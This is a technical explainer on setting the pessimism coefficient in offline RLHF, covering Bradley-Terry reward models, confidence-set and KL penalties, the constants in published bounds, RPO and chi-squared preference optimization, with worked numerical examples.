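# Setting the pessimism coefficient in offline RLHF when the constants in the theory are unknown

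## What is the pessimism coefficient, and why does offline RLHF need one?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward function to these preferences and then train a language model to produce responses that earn a high reward. In offline RLHF, all the preferences come from a dataset collected before training. The fitted reward is therefore least reliable on responses that annotators seldom or never compared, and training can push the model towards those responses.

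A common remedy is pessimism, which means scoring a policy (the model, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) below its estimated value, by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. The pessimism coefficient sets the size of this deduction. At zero, training relies entirely on the fitted reward, while at a very large value, the model hardly moves from where it started. The theoretical formula for the right value contains constants that nobody knows for a real language model.

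### From comparisons to a policy

Most of the theory rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a true reward r(x, y), and the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons give information only about differences in reward.

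Maximum likelihood then selects the reward function r̂, from some class of functions, that makes the recorded choices most probable. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the linear class r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features and θ is a list of unknown weights. For a language model, φ would come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed.

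The second stage starts from the reference policy π_ref, the model before preference training. The usual objective, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) motivates by the danger of exploiting errors in the reward model, is to maximize

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the trained policy π. The maximizer has the closed form π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β). A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and as β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest r̂.

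### Overoptimization and coverage

Overoptimization occurs when the learned proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Experimenters have measured it many times, but it can arise even without a language model or careless annotators. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the mechanism with a bandit, a problem with a single situation and a fixed set of actions. Suppose every action has a true reward of zero, and each action's estimated reward is the average of its noisy ratings, with some actions rated more often than others. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest one tends to be too high, because picking the maximum favors actions whose ratings happened to err upward. This is most likely for an action with only one rating, since its estimate is the noisiest. The same data determine both the estimation errors and the chosen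 policy, and Jin and colleagues call the resulting dependence a spurious correlation.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same problem for language models. A reward model trained on the starting policy's responses agrees with the true reward on similar responses. As optimization raises the reward model's score, it also shifts the distribution of responses, until the preference data no longer covers most of them.

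Coverage measures how well the data represent the responses a policy would give. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that π_ref generated the dataset and defines a coverage coefficient C(π) as the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. A larger C means worse coverage, and a policy that always gives a response which π_ref produces one time in a hundred has C = 100. Their standard is a guarantee whose data requirement grows with C for a single comparator policy, which is the policy the learned one is compared with. Algorithms that only maximize r̂ have a weaker guarantee, because their data requirement grows with the largest C of any policy in the class. For language models that is close to no guarantee, since the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

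### The radius and the multiplier

In the literature, the pessimism coefficient can be the radius of a confidence set, the multiplier on a subtracted penalty, or the weight on a divergence from the reference policy. For a linear reward, the radius and the multiplier are the same number.

A confidence set contains every reward function compatible with the data at a chosen error probability δ. In the linear case, it is the ellipsoid of weight vectors θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ̂‖_M ≤ ρ, where θ̂ is the fitted weight vector and ρ is the confidence radius. The matrix M is computed from the feature differences in the annotators' comparisons, with a small multiple of the identity added to keep it invertible. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many comparisons tested and long in the others. The pessimistic learner solves a max-min problem. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any reward function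 in the set assigns to it, then picks the policy with the highest score.

The inner minimum has a closed form. Let z be the policy's average feature vector, minus a fixed vector v. Moving the weights from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ changes the policy's value by Δᵀz, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the worst Δ in the ellipsoid lowers it by ρ times a norm of z. Hence

worst-case value = θ̂ᵀz − ρ · ‖M^(−1/2) z‖.

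The radius of the set is now the multiplier of a penalty. Zhu and colleagues use this identity in their algorithm. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, derive it for a family of differently shaped sets, on data with direct rewards instead of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also cap the length of θ. Where the cap cuts into the ellipsoid, the true minimum is slightly higher than the formula gives, so the formula is slightly more cautious than necessary.

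When the radius ρ is set to the smallest value the theory allows, the product ρ · ‖M^(−1/2) z‖ is the width Γ(π), a valid bound on the error of the policy's estimated value V̂(π). Multiplying this radius by c multiplies the penalty by c, so the penalized score is V̂(π) − cΓ(π), with c = 1 at the theory's smallest radius.

We subtract the vector v from the features because comparisons only inform us about differences. Zhu and colleagues give the case of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, so a penalty on the raw features can be arbitrarily large even though the difference between the responses is well measured. Subtracting v = (1, 0) from both removes the problem. Xiong and colleagues suggest setting v to the average features of the reference policy. The reference policy's penalty is then zero, and the penalty on any other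 policy reflects only the uncertainty about whether it improves on the reference.

### Two responses, one of them rarely seen

A small example shows how the pessimism coefficient works. Suppose annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B, with a baseline response, the one the reference policy normally gives. They prefer A in 240 of 400 comparisons and B in 3 of 4, so the observed win rates are 0.60 and 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response's win rate against a fixed baseline rises with its reward, so ranking responses by win rate also ranks them by reward.

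Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, gives a width of √(log 40 / (2N)) for a response with N comparisons. With 90% probability, both true win rates lie within these widths of the observed ones, 0.068 for A and 0.679 for B. Subtracting the width from the observed win rate gives the count-based lower confidence bound that Li and colleagues recover as a special case of their rule, in which the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. The baseline's win rate against itself is known to be 0.50.

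| c | Score of A | Score of B | Baseline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.500 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.614 | 0.500 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.566 | 0.410 | 0.500 | A |
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.071 | 0.500 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.498 | −0.269 | 0.500 | baseline |

The choice moves from B to A at c ≈ 0.25 and from A back to the baseline at c ≈ 1.47. We can't tell from the data whether the first move is an improvement. A response only as good as the baseline wins at least three comparisons out of four 31% of the time, so B's record may well be luck. But if B's true win rate is 0.75, moving to A lowers the win rate by 0.15. The second move is more clearly a loss, because 400 comparisons are decent evidence that A beats the baseline, and a coefficient about 1.5 times the theoretical minimum is enough to reject A anyway.

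### Why a lower bound on value is enough

The case for c ≥ 1 rests on a short piece of algebra, which Li and colleagues set out for bandits and which Jin and colleagues had given in an earlier form for sequential problems. Write V(π) for the true expected reward of a policy and L(π) = V̂(π) − cΓ(π) for its penalized score. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes L, and let π be any comparator. Then

V(π) − V(π̂) = [V(π) − L(π)] + [L(π) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − V(π̂)].

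The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ maximizes L. The last bracket is the amount by which the score overestimates the learned policy's value, and it cannot be positive either if L is a lower bound on V for every policy at once. The bound must hold for all policies simultaneously because the learner chooses π̂ after seeing the data, and a bound for a policy fixed in advance might not hold for π̂. The sum is therefore at most the first bracket, the gap between the comparator's true value and its score, which is at most (1 + c)Γ(π), or 2Γ(π) at c = 1.

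So the guarantee depends on how well the data cover the comparator, not on how well they cover bad policies. It also holds for all comparators simultaneously. If the data cover the best policy poorly but a fairly good one well, the learned policy must still be nearly as good as the fairly good one. At c = 0 the last bracket becomes V̂(π̂) − V(π̂), an error that can be as large as Γ(π̂), and π̂ may be the policy with the worst coverage. Pessimism does not remove the comparator's own uncertainty, and Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can for a class of linear problems.

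### A case in which the greedy policy fails

Zhu and colleagues prove that maximizing the fitted reward can fail no matter how much data there is. Their example has one prompt, four actions and true weights θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
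| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The best action, a₄, never appears in the data, but its features equal those of a₁ minus those of a₂, so the n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ give a good estimate of its reward. The weight on the first feature depends on only one comparison, between a₂ and a₃. The worse action, a₂, wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. When a₂ wins, the maximum-likelihood fit gives the first feature a positive weight, and the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂, losing at least 1 relative to a₄. The proof uses 0.26 for this probability and multiplies it by the probability that the other comparisons turn out typically, which is at least one half, so the expected loss is at least 0.13.

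The theorem gives a loss of at least 0.1 for every n > 1, but the printed proof assumes n > 500. The threshold seems to be a convenience, because a positive weight on the first feature is enough to rank a₁ or a₂ highest. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because every new comparison is also between a₁ and a₂.

The pessimistic policy's loss in the same example is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the norm in the penalty stays near 1 for a₄ while the radius shrinks as 1/√n, so the penalty for a₄ shrinks too. For a₁, the norm grows like √n and cancels the shrinking radius, so the penalty stays roughly constant, as it should for a reward that depends on one comparison. Zhu and colleagues built the example so that the greedy policy would fail. It proves that good coverage of the best action is not enough to ensure that a greedy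 policy does well, but how often real preference data resemble the example is an empirical question.

### The weight on a divergence

The β in the KL-regularized objective comes from a different problem, that of finding the policy with the highest fitted reward within a fixed KL distance of the reference. The standard way to solve this problem is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of distance. β is the size of that penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier, and a tighter limit on the distance corresponds to a larger β. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL distance near a target, so they choose the distance and β follows from it.

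A KL penalty is an imperfect form of pessimism about the reward. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for the penalty, since staying near the original policy keeps the new one within the coverage of the data. That argument is reasonable when π_ref generated the dataset, because responses that are rare under π_ref are then rare in the data too. But the KL divergence tracks that rarity poorly. A policy that always gives a response with probability 1/100 under π_ref has a divergence of 4.6. If the probability is 1/10,000, the divergence only doubles to 9.2, while the data contain a hundredth as many examples and the statistical error is about ten times as large. The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons cuts the error about tenfold but leaves the penalty unchanged unless someone changes β. Huang and colleagues conclude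 that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting to the reward model.

In practice, training estimates the divergence from sampled responses, and the sampled term log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is negative whenever the trained policy gives a response less probability than the reference did. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) points out that the penalty on a poor answer can then weaken or become a bonus. It adds a separate penalty on the reward model's uncertainty, with its own coefficient.

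Xiong and colleagues extend the decomposition to the KL-regularized objective, which adds a term that favours the learned policy. The overestimate of π̂ remains, so they still need a pessimistic reward to control it. One version of their algorithm therefore subtracts both an uncertainty penalty and a KL penalty, each with its own weight. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL term as a last-resort hedge, which limits how far the policy can move, and so how much harm a wrong reward can do, but does not correct the reward.

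An experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also suggests that a KL penalty partly substitutes for pessimism in the reward model, and that applying both at full strength can make the policy too conservative. With an ordinary proxy reward, the policy trained with a KL penalty performed much better than the one trained without it. With a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, the policy trained without the penalty did better, apparently because the penalty excluded good policies that the reward model already scored safely.

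The pessimism coefficient can be tied to the KL weight β. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward of each response as a probability distribution and derives the reward a cautious learner should use in its place. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², that reward is μ − σ²/(2β), so β also sets the uncertainty penalty. A larger KL weight means a smaller deduction for uncertainty. With σ = 0.5, the deduction is 1.25 at β = 0.1 and 0.125 at β = 1. Hahami and colleagues present the tie as a simplification and say that the two coefficients play distinct roles and need not coincide. The formula also requires σ, but a standard reward model outputs only a single number per response. Estimating σ from the disagreement among five separately trained reward models leaves a relative error of about 71% in the variance.

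## What coefficient does the theory prescribe, and which of its constants are unknown?

At c = 1 the multiplier on the penalty equals the confidence radius, so a theorem that proves a radius valid also prescribes a coefficient. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones is at most

ρ = C₀ · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²), with γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)),

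in the norm that the matrix M defines.

Developers know or choose n, d, δ and λ. There are n comparisons and d features, and δ is the error probability developers accept. λ is the small multiple of the identity inside M. It can be zero if the comparisons test every direction, and otherwise Zhu and colleagues suggest a value that makes the two terms under the root equal. L is an assumed upper bound on the length of any feature vector, and B is one on the length of the true weight vector, so no reward is larger than LB. C₀ is a universal constant, meaning it is the same for every problem, but the theorem gives no value for it.

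The log-likelihood has zero slope at the maximum-likelihood estimate. At the true weights, noise in the annotators' choices gives it a slope of size about √((d + log(1/δ))/n). For a given slope, the estimate is closer to the true weights when the log-likelihood curves more sharply. The proof therefore bounds the distance between them by dividing the slope by γ, the least curvature a comparison can contribute.

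The exponent in γ is LB in the lemma but 2LB in its proof. The proof uses 2LB because two feature vectors of length L can differ by a vector of length 2L. The theorem for rankings split into pairs also has 2LB, and it covers the same case when each ranking has two responses. So 2LB seems to be right, and C₀ can't absorb the difference, which grows exponentially with LB.

The table gives the radius for 60,000 comparisons, 4,096 features (a typical last-layer width for a model with seven billion parameters), δ = 0.05, λ = 0 and C₀ = 1.

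| LB | 1/γ, lemma | 1/γ, proof | ρ, lemma | ρ, proof | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 22 | 405 | 5.8 | 106 | 12 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,000 | 39 | 5,800 | 20 |

The last column follows from the assumptions alone. A reward gap can differ by at most 4LB between two permitted weight vectors, so their distance in this norm can't exceed 4LB. When ρ is larger than that, the confidence set contains every permitted weight vector. If v is the average feature vector of the reference policy, the reference policy then has the highest worst-case value, whatever the annotators preferred. With the proof's version of the formula and LB = 3, it takes about 4.7 million comparisons before the set excludes any permitted weight vector.

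### Why the reward range enters exponentially

The exponential is a property of Bradley-Terry data. If one response's reward is higher by 5, the worse response wins about one comparison in 150, and if it is higher by 6, about one in 400. In either case, twenty comparisons will probably all go the same way, and then the data can't distinguish the two gaps.

The statistical information that one comparison gives about a gap g is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This equals 1/(2 + e^g + e^(−g)), the formula for γ with g in place of LB. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 comparisons if the responses are equally good, 20 if the gap is 1, 90 if it is 3 and 600 if it is 5. Unanimous choices give only a lower limit on the gap. If a response wins 20 comparisons out of 20, we can be 95% confident that the gap is at least 1.8.

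The radius applies the worst case to every comparison, even if most pairs in the dataset are close. It is also too pessimistic about lopsided pairs. Their outcomes carry little information but are also less noisy, because the variance, like the information, is p(1 − p). The proof doesn't account for this, since it uses the same noise bound for every pair. In large samples the error grows only as 1/√γ, which follows from the asymptotic distribution that Zhu and colleagues derive for the maximum-likelihood estimator. The dependence on LB is still exponential, but with half the exponent. At LB = 5 with the exponent from the proof, that means a factor of about 150 instead of 22,000.

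### A condition on the penalty for sequential problems

For offline reinforcement learning, where a policy takes several actions in a row, Jin and colleagues prove that pessimism removes the spurious correlation as long as the penalty is an "uncertainty quantifier", a valid bound on the estimation error. This condition generalizes the requirement that c be at least 1 to any class of models. It specifies what a developer needs to verify but doesn't give a value for c.

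For linear problems, the theory does specify a penalty, but it only requires the penalty's absolute constant to be sufficiently large. The resulting guarantee matches the best achievable one up to factors of the dimension (the number of features) and the horizon (the number of actions in a row). Even if the constant were known, the penalty could therefore be too large by a factor that grows with the dimension. A reward model that scores whole responses has a horizon of one, so only the dimension matters in RLHF.

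### The weight on the adversarial reward in RPO

Reward models are neural networks, and their rewards are not linear in a fixed list of features. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, allow a general class of reward functions and do without an explicit confidence set. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), starts from the problem

max over π, min over r of { η · E[r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + 𝓛(r) }.

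Here y comes from the policy π and y′ from a baseline policy, which plays the same role as the vector v. 𝓛(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices, averaged over the comparisons. The objective scores the policy using the reward function that makes it look worst, with 𝓛(r) penalizing reward functions that contradict the data. A larger η gives this penalty less relative weight, so the policy's score becomes more pessimistic.

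In the linear case, if every comparison contributes the same curvature h and λ = 0, replacing 𝓛 with its quadratic approximation turns the adversary's choice into a penalty of (η/2h) · ‖M^(−1/2)z‖². RPO's penalty therefore grows with the square of this norm, while the confidence set's penalty is proportional to the norm itself, so RPO penalizes policies with very poor coverage relatively heavily.

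For rewards between 0 and R and N comparisons, the theorem sets

η = (1 + e^R)^(−2) · √(24 · log(N_ε/δ)/N) and β = 1/√N.

N_ε is the covering number of the reward class, the smallest number of functions such that every reward function in the class is within ε of one of them, where ε = 1/(6(1 + e^R)N). Its logarithm corresponds to d in the linear formula.

The value of η comes from balancing two errors. With κ = (1 + e^R)^(−2), the proof bounds the loss relative to a comparator π by

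C²η/(8κ²) + 3 · log(N_ε/δ)/(ηN) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where C measures how much larger a reward function's error can be on the comparator's responses than on the data. The first term is the price of being too pessimistic about the comparator, and it grows with η. The second is the statistical error that too little pessimism leaves uncontrolled. Setting the two equal at C = 1 gives the theorem's η. (The printed proof omits the factor κ when it sets η, but the final bound follows only if the factor is there.)

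The KL term can only increase this bound, so β = 0 minimizes it. Liu and colleagues include the term for practical reasons, because it gives the inner problem a closed-form solution. Setting β = 1/√N makes the term's contribution to the bound shrink as fast as the other errors. In this theorem, only η protects against overestimated rewards, so a developer who increases β to be safer is relying on a different argument.

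The next table uses N = 60,000, the approximate number of prompts in UltraFeedback, which is one of the two preference datasets in the RPO experiments. It also uses an assumed value of 1,000 for log(N_ε/δ). With these values, β is about 0.004.

| R | η in the theorem | η with a tighter slope bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.004 |

The last column corrects a loose step in the proof, which needs the smallest slope of σ between −R and R. The slope is σ(1 − σ), and the proof multiplies the smallest values of the two factors, although these occur at opposite ends of the range. The true minimum is larger than this product by a factor of e^R, which is about 150 at R = 5. Both columns make the same assumptions about annotators and models.

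The guarantee behind the first η in the table is also vacuous at this sample size. At R = 1 the bound on the loss is at least 1.09 even with C = 0, but no policy can lose more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The tighter slope lowers the bound to 0.40(C² + 1) plus the KL term, or about 0.8 at C = 1, which still rules out very little. So even a developer who knew R and N_ε would have little reason to trust the prescribed value at this sample size.

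### The value used in the RPO experiments

To make the problem practical, Liu and colleagues write the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The loss then becomes

DPO loss + ηβ · imitation loss.

The DPO loss comes from direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. The imitation loss is the average of −log π(y|x) over the baseline policy's responses, and the experiments use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. The step requires conditions on the reward class, such as a form of convexity, that a neural network may not satisfy.

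Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with about seven billion parameters, both with η = 0.005. They chose this value without using the theorem, by comparing results on the test split of each training dataset. They used other prompts from that split for the later evaluation.

By the paper's wording, 0.005 is η, so the weight on the imitation loss is 0.005β. But the table of training settings contradicts the text. It has no row for β and gives "eta" as 0.01 for one series and 0.05 for the other. These are most likely values of β under the wrong label, which would make the weight 0.00005 in the first series and 0.00025 in the second. If the code instead applied 0.005 as the whole weight, η would be 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Anyone copying the number should also check how their code normalizes the likelihood loss, because the theorem uses an average over comparisons,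 and η must be N times larger if the code sums over them.

If log(N_ε/δ) is 1,000, then 0.005, taken as η, is about a ninth of the theorem's value at R = 1, equal to it at R ≈ 2.3, and about 180 times it at R = 5. It also matches the formula at R = 1 if the logarithm is 12, and at R = 5 if the logarithm is 31 million. Because R and the logarithm are both unknown, the formula can match almost any tuned value, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute it.

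The formula's dependence on dataset size can be tested. Judging by its name, the second series' dataset had about 7,000 comparisons, so with the same R and N_ε, its η should have been about three times as large as the first's. Tuning gave 0.005 for both. This is weak evidence against the 1/√N scaling, since the models also differed and R may have differed too.

### What could supply the unknowns

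The unknowns in these formulas are of five kinds.

| Unknown | Where it appears | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Constants left by the proof | C₀, the "sufficiently large" constant, slack in γ and κ | A tighter proof |
| Bounds on the reward's size | L, B, R | Mostly an assumption |
| Complexity of the model class | d, N_ε | Known for fixed features, otherwise an assumption or new theory |
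| Coverage of the comparator | The guarantee, but not the coefficient | Data, for a named policy and known features |
| Misspecification | No term | Only the assumption that there is none |

C₀ is the easiest unknown to supply. Putting numbers into the inequalities in Zhu and colleagues' proof gives C₀ = √3 when λ = 0. The noise in each comparison takes one of two values exactly 1 apart, and using this fact halves C₀ to about 0.87, so the value of 1 in the first table is slightly cautious. Some later confidence sets have explicit constants.

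Looseness in the rest of a formula can matter far more. For rankings of K responses, Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full maximum-likelihood estimator has an extra factor of K² in the radius, which is 16 for four responses and 81 for nine, while their bound for the method that splits each ranking into pairs has no such factor. Yet they show that the full estimator is more accurate in large samples, and it was also more accurate in their simulations with four and nine responses. They consider the dependence on K an artifact of the analysis. A developer who took both radii literally would apply the larger penalty to the more accurate estimator.

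They also describe the pessimistic method as optimal up to a constant factor. This holds for the number of features, the number of comparisons and the coverage, but their lower bound doesn't contain 1/γ, so it doesn't show how much of that exponential factor is necessary.

The reward bound R has to hold for every response to every prompt, including those that nobody compared. More comparisons can improve the estimates of reward gaps between responses in the data, but the gaps outside it still have to be assumed. Clipping the fitted reward to a chosen range doesn't help, because the assumption concerns the true reward. If B is too small, the set of permitted weights may exclude the true ones, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Raising LB from 3 to 5 as a safety margin multiplies the radius in the proof's version by 54.

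In RPO the two errors have opposite effects on the coefficient. A larger R means a larger confidence radius but a smaller η. The likelihood term penalizes the adversary for contradicting the data, but when preferences are nearly certain, even a large change in a reward gap barely affects the likelihood. A small η is then enough to let the adversary change the reward substantially. So a developer who overstates R to be cautious makes the confidence set more pessimistic but RPO less pessimistic.

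The constant d measures the complexity of the model class. With the fixed features that Zhu and colleagues assume, d is the width of the last layer. They note that in practice the features can also change during reward training, and they leave open how to construct a valid radius for slowly changing features.

For a network trained in full, the covering number typically grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If its logarithm were 7 billion, one for each parameter, the theorem's η at R = 1 would be about 120 instead of 0.046. Using 1,000 for the logarithm assumes that a pretrained network's effective complexity is far smaller than its parameter count. That may well be true, but the theorem provides no way to measure this complexity. Collecting more data doesn't determine N_ε either, and increases it slightly because ε shrinks as N grows.

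Neither prescription requires the developer to know how well the data cover the comparator, so one coefficient gives a guarantee against all comparators at once. If C were known for a particular comparator, dividing the theorem's value of η by C would minimize the bound, and the error would then grow in proportion to C instead of C² + 1. At C = 10, this would make the statistical part of the bound about five times smaller. But the definition of C involves the true reward, so nobody can compute it directly.

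In the linear case, developers can compute the norm in the penalty for any policy they specify, but they can't compute it for the best policy because they don't know which one that is. Chi-squared preference optimization uses a divergence that tracks coverage more closely than KL does, but developers still have to choose the divergence's weight.

Both theorems assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward belongs to the class being fitted. Liu and colleagues use the second assumption in their proof when they evaluate the adversary's problem at the true reward. Suppose the class is misspecified, and its best function fits worse than the true reward by an average of m per comparison. Repeating the proof with that function adds m/η to the bound, plus the function's error on the learned policy's responses. With η = 0.005, a misfit of 0.001 adds 0.2. Because the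 prescribed η falls as 1/√N, the m/η term grows as √N, so following the formula on a larger dataset can make the bound worse.

Zhu and colleagues' extension to nonlinear rewards has a similar problem. The radius has an extra term that depends on how strongly the reward function curves as its weights change. This term does not shrink as n grows, so more preference data cannot reduce the radius for a neural reward model below a fixed level. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove the term.

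## What does it cost to set the coefficient too low or too high?

Nobody can compute the coefficient that the theory prescribes, so any value a developer uses is probably too low or too high. The decomposition that justified c ≥ 1 also bounds the loss for other values of c. The comparator still contributes at most (1 + c)Γ(π), and the learned policy's score exceeds its true value by at most (1 − c)Γ(π̂). Hence

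V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ (1 + c)Γ(π) + (1 − c)Γ(π̂).

When c is at least 1, the last term is zero or negative, and only the comparator's coverage matters. Increasing c from 1 to 2 raises the bound from 2Γ(π) to 3Γ(π). When c is below 1, the bound also includes the width of the learned policy, which may lie where data are scarce. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the learner picks the baseline at c = 1.5, and its win rate is at most 0.17 below A's. At c = 0.2, it picks B, which annotators compared only four times, and the bound on how far its win rate falls below A's is 0.62.

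A small shortfall below 1 is less serious than a large one. Let G be the learned policy's estimated advantage over the comparator, V̂(π̂) − V̂(π). The learner accepts a wider policy only if G makes up for the larger penalty, so Γ(π̂) is at most Γ(π) + G/c. Substituting this into the bound gives, for c between 0 and 1,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ 2Γ(π) + G · (1 − c)/c.

The extra loss is at most G/9 at c = 0.9, G at c = 0.5 and 9G at c = 0.1, where G is the estimated advantage. More data doesn't necessarily reduce it, because G stays large as long as some rarely compared response has a high fitted reward.

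The harm from too much pessimism is also limited. If the features are centered on the reference policy, that policy has zero width, and the learned policy's shortfall relative to it is at most (1 − c)Γ(π̂). This bound is never positive when c ≥ 1, so an overly cautious learner can forgo all the improvement the data would have supported, but it does no worse than the reference policy, except with probability δ. This guarantee no longer holds when c < 1.

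These thresholds assume that Γ is the tightest valid width. If a proof gives a Γ ten times wider than necessary, c = 0.1 is safe, and c = 1 raises the bound from 2 to 11 times the tightest width. A tuned coefficient far below 1 may therefore work well because the formula is loose, even if pessimism is essential.

### Why worst-case rates don't single out pessimism

The inequality compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that a less cautious learner does worse. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that such a learner does no worse by one common standard. They study a bandit with k actions and a fixed number of noisy ratings for each. Their rules add a multiple of 1/√(number of ratings), which can be negative, to each action's average rating and pick the action with the highest total. In the notation used here, c = 1 subtracts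 the full width, c = 0 is the greedy rule, and c = −1 is an optimistic rule that adds the width.

For every c between −1 and 1, they prove that the worst-case expected loss is at most 12√(log(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of ratings of the least-rated action. No rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The inequality above suggests why the bound doesn't depend on c. In the worst case, the comparator and the learned policy can both have the largest width, Γ_max, and then (1 + c)Γ_max + (1 − c)Γ_max = 2Γ_max for any c. If the best action has only one rating, no value of c will reliably identify it.

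On individual problems the rules behave differently, and the bounds of Xiao and colleagues show what each rule needs from the data.

| Rule | Data that guarantee a small loss |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic, c = 1 | Many ratings of one good action |
| Greedy, c = 0 | Many ratings of one good action and of every worse action |
| Optimistic, c = −1 | Many ratings of every action worse than some good one |

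In simulations with 100 actions, the pessimistic rule did best when most ratings were of the best or tenth-best action. The optimistic rule did best when the good actions had very few ratings, because the worse actions had enough ratings to be ruled out.

The conditions for pessimism are much easier to meet when there are many actions. Suppose a randomly chosen half of ten actions has plentiful ratings and the rest have one each. Then, with a probability of at least 99.6%, the pessimistic rule has a smaller bound on its loss than the optimistic rule. With two actions, the guaranteed probability is only one half. Actual losses in the simulations followed the same trend. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, and the data usually come from a model that already gives reasonable ones, so preference data probably favor pessimism. But for prompts on which the reference policy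 nearly always responds badly, pessimism keeps the trained policy close to bad responses.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which its loss exceeds that of a better-suited rule by a factor that grows without limit as data accumulate. Both losses are tiny in the problems they construct, so the large ratio makes little practical difference there. With 100 ratings of each of two actions, for example, the greedy rule picks the worse one in fewer than one dataset in a trillion.

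One justification for pessimism adjusts for the difficulty of each problem by dividing the loss by the error a good estimator would make in predicting the best action's reward if the best action were known. This ratio never exceeds a constant times √(log n) for the pessimistic rule, where n is the total number of ratings, but it can exceed any multiple of √(log n) for the greedy and optimistic rules. Under this criterion, the loss has to be small only when the best action's reward can be predicted well from the data, so someone who cares equally about problems where the best action is almost absent from the data has no reason to adopt it.

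### The price of not knowing the coverage

When the coefficient is a weight on a divergence, no single value corresponds to c = 1, because the penalty doesn't grow in proportion to the width. Huang and colleagues analyze this case for chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). Their method changes one line of the DPO loss, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the probability ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty, and β weights both.

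The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (z − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. It equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalizing it directly penalizes poor coverage. The KL term is included so that χPO can express the reward in terms of the policy, and giving it a smaller weight doesn't change the guarantee.

Let ε be the typical error in the fitted reward gaps between responses sampled from the reference policy. For a fixed β, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constants and with probability at least 1 − δ,

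V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient. The bound holds for all comparators simultaneously.

The first term is the statistical error on the comparator, and βC is the loss from being too pessimistic about it. The last term is the loss from being too optimistic about the learned policy. For any policy, the error of the estimated value is at most about ε√C(π), while the penalty is βC(π). The penalty therefore exceeds the error once C(π) is larger than (ε/β)². Below that point the penalty may be too small, but the error is at most about ε²/β.

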